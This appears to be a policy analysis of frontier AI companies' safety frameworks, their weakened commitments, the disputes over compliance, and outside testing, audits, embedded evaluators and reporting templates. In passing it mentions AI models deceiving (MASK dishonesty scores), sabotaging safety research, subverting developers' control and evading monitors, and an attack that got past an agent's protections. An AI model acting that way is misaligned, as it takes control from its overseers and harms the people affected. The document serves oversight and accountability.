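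The median score on safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent, because companies mostly describe research they intend to do. This gives outsiders nothing to check, though it may honestly reflect the state of the science.

Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility makes sense while nobody knows which safeguards will work. They conclude that the current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to holding them to account. This is a problem for California, whose law relies on the frameworks for accountability.

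### Weaker wording without an explanation

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them.

| Framework | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside red teams test the safeguards | xAI "may" show outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, same revision | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" |
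| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3 | A safety case "will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, same revision | AI research threshold gives an example: twice the rate of progress of 2020–2024 | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, same revision | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

A company may have good reasons for such changes. It might have learned that an old threshold was badly chosen, or do more in practice than it now promises. But according to Stelling and colleagues, the companies gave no clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether they were applying what they had learned or backing away from their commitments.

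xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out. This timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but it gives xAI more reason to explain the change.

A reader who saves each version can find many of these changes by searching for the verbs and checking whether, for example, "will" has become "may". Deleted numbers are also easy to spot.

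### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it takes account of Anthropic's rewrite. Its grades for safety frameworks are:

- Anthropic: B−
- OpenAI: C+
- Google DeepMind: C
- Meta: C−
- xAI: D
- Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud: D−
- DeepSeek and Mistral: F

The index uses the same four headings as SaferAI, but each of its seven experts reads the evidence and gives every company a single grade for its framework, weighing the four parts as they see fit. The institute averages these grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

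A panel can allow for things that a fixed list of criteria misses, such as a clause that seems sound but would be useless in practice. It can also consider evidence outside a company's framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, so SaferAI would have had nothing to score, but the panel could still rate them. The institute says those ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

The drawback of the panel's grades is that readers can't trace them back to their causes. Google DeepMind could look up and dispute SaferAI's reasoning on each criterion behind its 11 per cent for governance, but it would have only the panel's written comments to explain why it got a C rather than a C+.

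Anthropic and OpenAI lead under both methods, but the order of Google DeepMind and Meta differs. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta makes more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models. A one-point gap means very little when scores depend on judgement, so the two rankings hardly conflict. The panel's B− and SaferAI's 34 per cent for Anthropic are also compatible, because they use different scales and cover different versions of its policy.

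### How pause pledges changed

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of them make the decision to pause depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's pledge had an exception before the 2026 rewrite. Under version 2.2, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. It promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and invest significantly in pressing the US government to act.

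Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework added a clause that lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards in response to a rival, and Meta's thresholds apply only to a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage. But when each company's standard depends on its rivals' standards, one company can lower the standard for all of them by relaxing its own. To use its old exception, Anthropic would at least have had to admit that the risk was high, and outsiders could have noticed if it hadn't.

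Version 3.0 went further and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do, and separately recommends a stricter set for the whole industry. The recommendations don't bind anyone, including Anthropic.

More recent statements about pausing are heavily conditional. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals don't define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so they fail most of the five questions. When companies paused training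 in 2026, it was mostly management's choice.

### The argument over Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't clearly show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had become less interested in safety rules. Third, a company might be unable to meet the stricter requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

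Critics doubt that a promise is worth much if the company can drop it when it becomes burdensome. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the industry-wide retreat a "moving goalpost", and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse its own. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these commitments. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She expects other companies to follow Anthropic towards weaker rules.

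Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has published a long defence of it. He argues that Anthropic should never have given the impression that it would stop while others continued. In his view, pausing alone under present conditions would look alarmist and encourage competitors. He also thinks it would come too early to persuade anyone, because a company can lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous.

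Karnofsky also thinks the old policy harmed Anthropic's work. Some of the safeguards it required, such as those against jailbreaks, were difficult but achievable, and the policy got many teams to work on them. The safeguards at the next level were so far out of reach that they gave staff little to aim for. Gallagher quotes him as saying there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since the opposite finding could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

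Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used its exception when the time came, but Karnofsky rejected this option. Staff would have had to work to two incompatible plans, and he expected that using the exception would cause no public alarm and would teach other companies that they could abandon such promises without consequence. He may be right about the public reaction, but governments would have learned more from an open admission that the company was going ahead despite unacceptable risk than they do from a revised policy.

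Karnofsky's point about pressure is the most persuasive part of the defence, but it also supports conclusions other than his. If a company is tempted to underestimate a danger because a high estimate would have consequences it wants to avoid, it can remove those consequences or let someone else make the estimate. Anthropic removed the consequences immediately. Version 3.0 of its policy also provides for outside review of risk reports, but did not require it for the models Anthropic had at the time. Karnofsky concedes that the requirement should ideally start earlier, and that nothing in the policy's text guarantees good reports.

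Anthropic therefore replaced a major promise with smaller ones that are easier to check. Outsiders could hardly check the original promise because it depended on the company's own reading of an ambiguous threshold. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained the change at length, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The most detailed public allegation that a developer broke its own safety framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The dispute is about what OpenAI had to do after the model met the framework's trigger, which nobody disputes it did.

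The Midas Project alleges that the High rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. It acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

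OpenAI denies a breach. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company argues the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report. It also said that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

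Several outside readers rejected this interpretation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. (Encode's founder sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel.) Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argues that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

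Even on OpenAI's reading, the company treated uncertainty inconsistently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no definitive test, but concluded from indirect evidence that the model lacked the ability and that the safeguards were unnecessary. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have applied those safeguards.

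OpenAI could also have avoided much of the dispute by revising the sentence before the release, as SB 53 allows. Critics would then have argued about whether the rule was wise. Instead, the company interpreted its own rule in the report that accompanied the model, when one reading would have delayed the release.

However, outsiders could make this allegation partly because OpenAI disclosed the problem. A company that published less would have been harder to accuse, which is a reason not to judge companies by the number of allegations against them.

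### Late cards and a broken limit

It is easier to show that a developer did not publish a document than that it did not put a safeguard in place. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no model card, although Stelling and colleagues note that it had committed to share evaluation results. xAI's framework was still a draft at the time, and no American law yet required a report.

xAI's next case involved its limit of 50 per cent for dishonesty in the MASK test. One week after publishing the limit, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control may be greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

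This is the clearest breach of the cases here, because xAI had published a limit and the score was far above it. Unless the framework already exempted coding models, the company's reply amounts to changing the rule after seeing the result. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just within the limit.

The Google case is harder to settle. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but Google published none with the release.

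A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

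Google may have kept its commitment even if Gallagher is right. Its framework requires evaluations, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to publish the results. Google could therefore have complied by running the tests and keeping the results private, but outsiders could not check whether it ran them.

The legal position could be different, because SB 53 requires a transparency report for substantially modified frontier models as well as new ones (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Google's position would depend on whether Deep Think was running on a new or substantially modified frontier model on 12 February. Only Google can confirm this, unless the state investigates.

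### Enforcement under SB 53

A brief news search found no enforcement action under SB 53 as of November 2026, though it could have missed one. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The National Law Review notes that private parties have no right to sue over noncompliance, so the Midas Project can complain but can't take OpenAI to court. Employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

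The state also has little precedent to work with. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, treats the law as still at the start of its implementation. For example, California has yet to settle how detailed a framework must be, which will affect how easily a company can defend itself by calling its own wording ambiguous. The White House added to the uncertainty in March 2026 by recommending that Congress override state AI laws.

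Companies can also reduce their exposure by choosing which document the law applies to. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. SaferAI's score of 34 per cent for Anthropic covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy, which SaferAI chose because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI has also had a separate framework for legal compliance since May 2026. Before relying on a firm promise in a company's best-known policy, a reader should check whether it also appears in the company's legal compliance document.

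## What outside testers, reviewers and auditors add

Many disputes about broken commitments depend on records that only the company holds. Google could settle the argument over Deep Think, for example, by showing someone outside the company which tests it ran on the update and when. Outsiders can test a developer's model, review its reasoning about risk, or audit whether it followed its own rules. Companies may call any of these an "assessment", so it helps to check which one a document refers to.

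| | Test of the model | Review of the reasoning | Audit of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | Did the company do what its rules require? |
| Access needed | The model, ideally also without safeguards, and enough time and computing power | The unredacted report, the evidence behind it and answers from staff | Decision records, logs, internal messages and private interviews |
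| Who chooses and pays | The company chooses; some non-profits take no payment | At Anthropic, the company chooses and its Trust approves | No settled practice |
| Who may publish | Depends on the contract | The reviewer, often subject to redactions or the company's approval | No settled practice |
| What a clean result proves | The testers found no problem with the time and settings they had | The conclusion follows from the evidence the reviewers saw | The company kept its rules in the cases examined, however weak the rules are |

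### Tests of the model

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about critical capabilities and safeguards, but outside testers are most useful when they find something the developer missed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI post, the center found two new security flaws and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Without that test, a reader of OpenAI's documents would have known about the protections but not about the attack. The public knows about the attack because OpenAI published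 it, and the quick fix reflects well on the company, so less flattering findings may have stayed private.

Since then, the US government has set up a broader programme that reveals even less. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the framework by early August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive".

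The programme may still make models safer, since government specialists know things about weapons that companies don't. But outsiders don't know which tests the government ran on Astra, what standard it applied or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. A system card that mentions government testing without giving findings shows only that the testing took place.

### Reviews of the company's reasoning

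Reviewers read the company's written argument and judge whether its evidence is good enough. Anthropic's risk reports are the main example. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only under certain conditions, and its models did not meet them when version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Anthropic has revised the policy several times, so the current version may set different conditions.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since version 3.2, of 29 April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the selection and to request a review of a risk report. The Trust can therefore block a reviewer who seems too close to the company. It is unclear from the word "request" in the change log whether Anthropic must agree to such a review.

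Anthropic has sought reviews that its policy did not yet require, and METR has completed at least three. For the pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. For the 2026 report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again provided an unredacted copy and other material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would improve some parts.

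The third review covers the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with the dangers of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it did not publish: its own research tests, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how its staff used its models. The report only summarised the results.

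Readers who have only those summaries can hardly judge the evidence behind them. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic, and it tries to mark where non-public evidence shaped its conclusions. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

METR published both of its 2026 reviews in two versions. The first covers the report as METR received it, and the second covers changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the public text. METR recommends reading the first version of both the sabotage review (METR, 2026) and the review on automated research (METR, 2026). This is good advice, because a reader who sees only the second version may never learn how METR judged the original argument.

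Reviewers need both access and the right to publish their findings. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If no review appears, outsiders won't know whether SecureBio is still working on it or Anthropic refused permission. Stelling and colleagues found no framework in which a company promises not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

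### Audits and the four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for going further. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information. They would check a company against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, so their work would include parts of all three checks.

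The audit would cover the whole company. A model can cause harm before anyone outside can use it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and a test of a released product would miss that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- theft of models or user data, and tampering with them
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

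The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Evidence and access | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
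| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader judgement of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions taken on trust; covers all the relevant systems, processes and risks | A judgement that depends much less on the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect serious deception by the company | No materially significant deception took place | Not yet feasible |

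The evidence can include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. The auditor would need more of this evidence for a wider audit or a higher level.

At the first two levels, a company that wanted to deceive its auditor might still succeed. A clean AAL-1 result therefore means much less than someone used to financial audits would expect. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level and scope, and findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. For instance, a review of Claude Opus 4.6 is poor evidence about Opus 5.5, which has different abilities and safeguards.

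An audit can also produce a precise result if the company has made a precise promise, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for either dismissing a critical security alert or pausing the activity. Suppose an auditor drew 300 such alerts at random from a year's log and found that staff had met the limit every time. The auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence, using the 3/n approximation, that staff missed it in no more than about 1 per cent of cases. The calculation would be invalid if OpenAI had picked the alerts itself, and even a random sample would miss violations that never set off an alert.

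To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They want a body modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies to supervise AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain work from the scheme.

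### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. They could then verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which is what outsiders are least able to check.

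The consulting firm Accenture was the first partner Anthropic named. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of tie in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture has more to lose from a damning report than an evaluator that has no joint business with Anthropic.

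The arrangement with METR is more promising. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. This access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although it excludes the model's architecture.

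On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an outside check. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are public in some detail and differ greatly from METR's terms at Anthropic.

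| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Main access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |
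| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Substantive talks only with approved staff, unless OpenAI is told | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public | Redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

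Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. If Transluce found a danger in a similar model, it could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee but not the public.

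Both organisations at least have the right to explain what they were unable to check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and record its own working conditions under a published standard called AEF-1. Audit Cards, another proposed format, would serve a similar purpose. Readers should look for these disclosures before reading the findings, since a reassuring report means little if OpenAI refused to provide the evidence most likely to contradict it.

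Critics of the programme focus on evaluators' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what outsiders examine.

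Even when employees talk, Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but a company could also use it to keep a true and damaging account out of a report. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

Some employees may also be afraid to speak to outside assessors. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the firings are likely to make other staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

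OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

The biggest gap in the four groups' work for OpenAI is that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. thezvi, who welcomes the choice of partners, points this out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The groups could find that a monitor misses sabotage, but their work would not settle a dispute over what OpenAI's framework requires, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices, so its forthcoming reports may come closer to a compliance audit.

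### Which checks are compulsory

Of the main routes to outside checks in the United States, only the Illinois law will make audits compulsory.

| Route | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | Starts only in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A registry of AI auditors | Developers need not hire one |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators inside the companies | The companies set the terms |
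| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary, with no common level of access |
| US pre-release testing | Government access before release | Voluntary and confidential |

The value of the Illinois audits will depend heavily on the standard auditors apply. If auditors check a company only against its own framework, the company could improve its results by weakening the framework's wording. Readers can judge the first reports by the standard the auditor used, the records it saw and the number of cases it sampled.

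California's registry may make it easier to find auditors and learn who they are. It doesn't directly increase the number of audits, because developers still choose whether to hire an auditor.

Trump presented the White House accord on 29 September. He encouraged the companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", CNBC reports. Anthropic cites the accord alongside its METR arrangement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links its much narrower pilots to the same commitment. Because both companies can cite the accord for such different arrangements, signing it is weak evidence of how closely outsiders can examine a company.

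A company can end or narrow any of the voluntary arrangements, so even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company's goodwill for continued access. A court doesn't need that goodwill to obtain information. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Whichever laws the case rests on, the state may be able to demand internal documents, including messages that evaluators working inside OpenAI can't read.

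## Standardised reporting and metrics

Each company chooses its own tests, describes them in its own way and sets its own thresholds, so even an evaluator with full access to one company can't tell readers whether its models are safer than a rival's. Many people therefore want a common standard, but they use "standard" to mean three different things.

| What companies would share | Example | Problem it would remove | Problem it would leave |
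|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | Every card states how many questions a test has and who graded the answers | Readers struggle to find information or notice that it is missing | Companies may still run different tests |
| Test procedure | Every model takes the same test with the same tools and computing budget | Readers can't compare scores across companies | Nobody has decided which score is too dangerous |
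| Numerical threshold | Every company adds safeguards if its model scores above 50 per cent | Each company decides for itself when a model needs stronger safeguards | The number may be badly chosen, or the test may stop working |

A shared threshold is of little use without a shared test procedure. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 59 per cent when it had to pick one correct answer per question, but 44 per cent when it had to find all the correct answers. The two versions also had slightly different questions. A rule requiring safeguards for models that score above 50 per cent would have applied to o3 only under the single-answer version.

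CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already uses a shared procedure. When it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it placed American and Chinese models on one scale with 95 per cent confidence intervals. A model 400 points higher on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91 per cent (odds of 10 to 1). From these results, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at the time.

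Shared thresholds are the furthest from existing practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". This change would make Anthropic's decisions easier to check, but those decisions could be compared with OpenAI's only if both companies used the same measure.

### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a detailed template for reporting dangerous-capability tests, with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks. It leaves out red teaming and studies that compare people working with and without a model, although many of the same details matter there. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

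| Group | Criteria | What a company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would show a model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the source of the answer key, the graders and how far they agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
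| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

Some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones, so no single test normally has to meet all 28. A company gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point if it also supplies all or most of the further details. For the uncertainty criterion, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs.

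A company gets credit only for information in the model's own report, so a human score that the benchmark's designers published elsewhere doesn't count unless the company repeats it. This spares readers from piecing the evidence together. If a company can't safely publish a detail, it can show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. It can also black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question.

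Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to three cards from spring 2025. For ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, OpenAI's o3 card met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly. The same card met 8 of 22 for another test. The best-reported test in the Claude Opus 4 card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card met 5 of 19. These counts combine full and partial credit, so the o3 card's 11 of 20 could be worth from 5.5 to 11 points.

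The companies could improve a lot by copying one another, since 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison were partly met by at least one card. No card met the other seven, which included providing a sample question, describing elicitation in enough detail and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti co-wrote STREAM, so they were marking the companies against their own standard. They sent each company its assessment and considered any objections before finalising it.

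The Gemini 2.5 Pro card shows how much a missing baseline can matter. Google compared the model's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how capable the model was. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found Gemini ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model, however, because the experts took a harder version of the test, in which they had to find every correct answer.

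### Scoring o3's virology test

The o3 card is old, but it is a useful example because Reed and colleagues studied it closely. The points below apply STREAM's scale, on seven of the criteria, to what they report about the virology test.

| Criterion | What the o3 card gives | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question and answer | None | 0 |
| Answer format | One correct choice per question | 0.5 or 1 |
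| Elicitation methods | Not enough detail | 0 |
| Score | 59 per cent, the same as the earlier model o1 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Uncertainty | No confidence interval | 0 |
| Human score | Included | 0.5 or 1 |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | Nothing specific | 0 |

The total is between 1.5 and 3 points out of 7, partly because some of the scoring depends on judgement. For instance, to get full credit for the answer format, a company must explain any departure from the method the test's designers recommend. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, published its recommendation only after OpenAI had released the o3 card, so markers might disagree about whether to excuse the missing explanation.

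Readers can use the score to see what to ask OpenAI for, but not to judge whether the test was any good. Even if OpenAI had supplied every missing detail and earned 7 out of 7, o3 would still have tied with o1 at 59 per cent. When SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier format had probably reached its limit, hiding real progress in a dangerous skill. An expert with full documentation might have suspected this, but would have needed a better test to confirm it.

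Readers can apply the last group of criteria to a newer card even when its main biology test falls outside STREAM. In its November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concludes that the model has not reached the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons and gives its evidence, which should earn the card at least half a point. But if thezvi is right that Anthropic never made clear what higher result would have crossed the threshold, the card gets no points for the criterion on what would have changed the conclusion. That gap would matter more to the release decision than, say, a missing description of how Anthropic recruited the graders.

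### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two other templates have nearly the same name. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed *EvalCards*, a short summary for a general-purpose model. The developer lists the kinds of input and output it tested, the languages, and the benchmark, metric, prompting method and score for each ability, and reports safety tests in the same way. The card also has space for outside risk assessments, with the evaluator's name and a link. Dhar and colleagues want each card to come with a form for challenging its claims and a published timetable for replies, which the other templates here don't offer in the same detail.

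The cards filled in from existing documents show that a standard layout quickly exposes gaps. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, lists 63 languages and 11 capability benchmarks, but 6 of the 11 scores have no stated metric. Its safety section contains only "N.A", a poor entry because readers can't tell whether nobody ran a test or the developer kept the result private. The card for OLMo 2, an open model, gives a safety score of 80.6 without stating what it measures, and lists no outside risk assessment.

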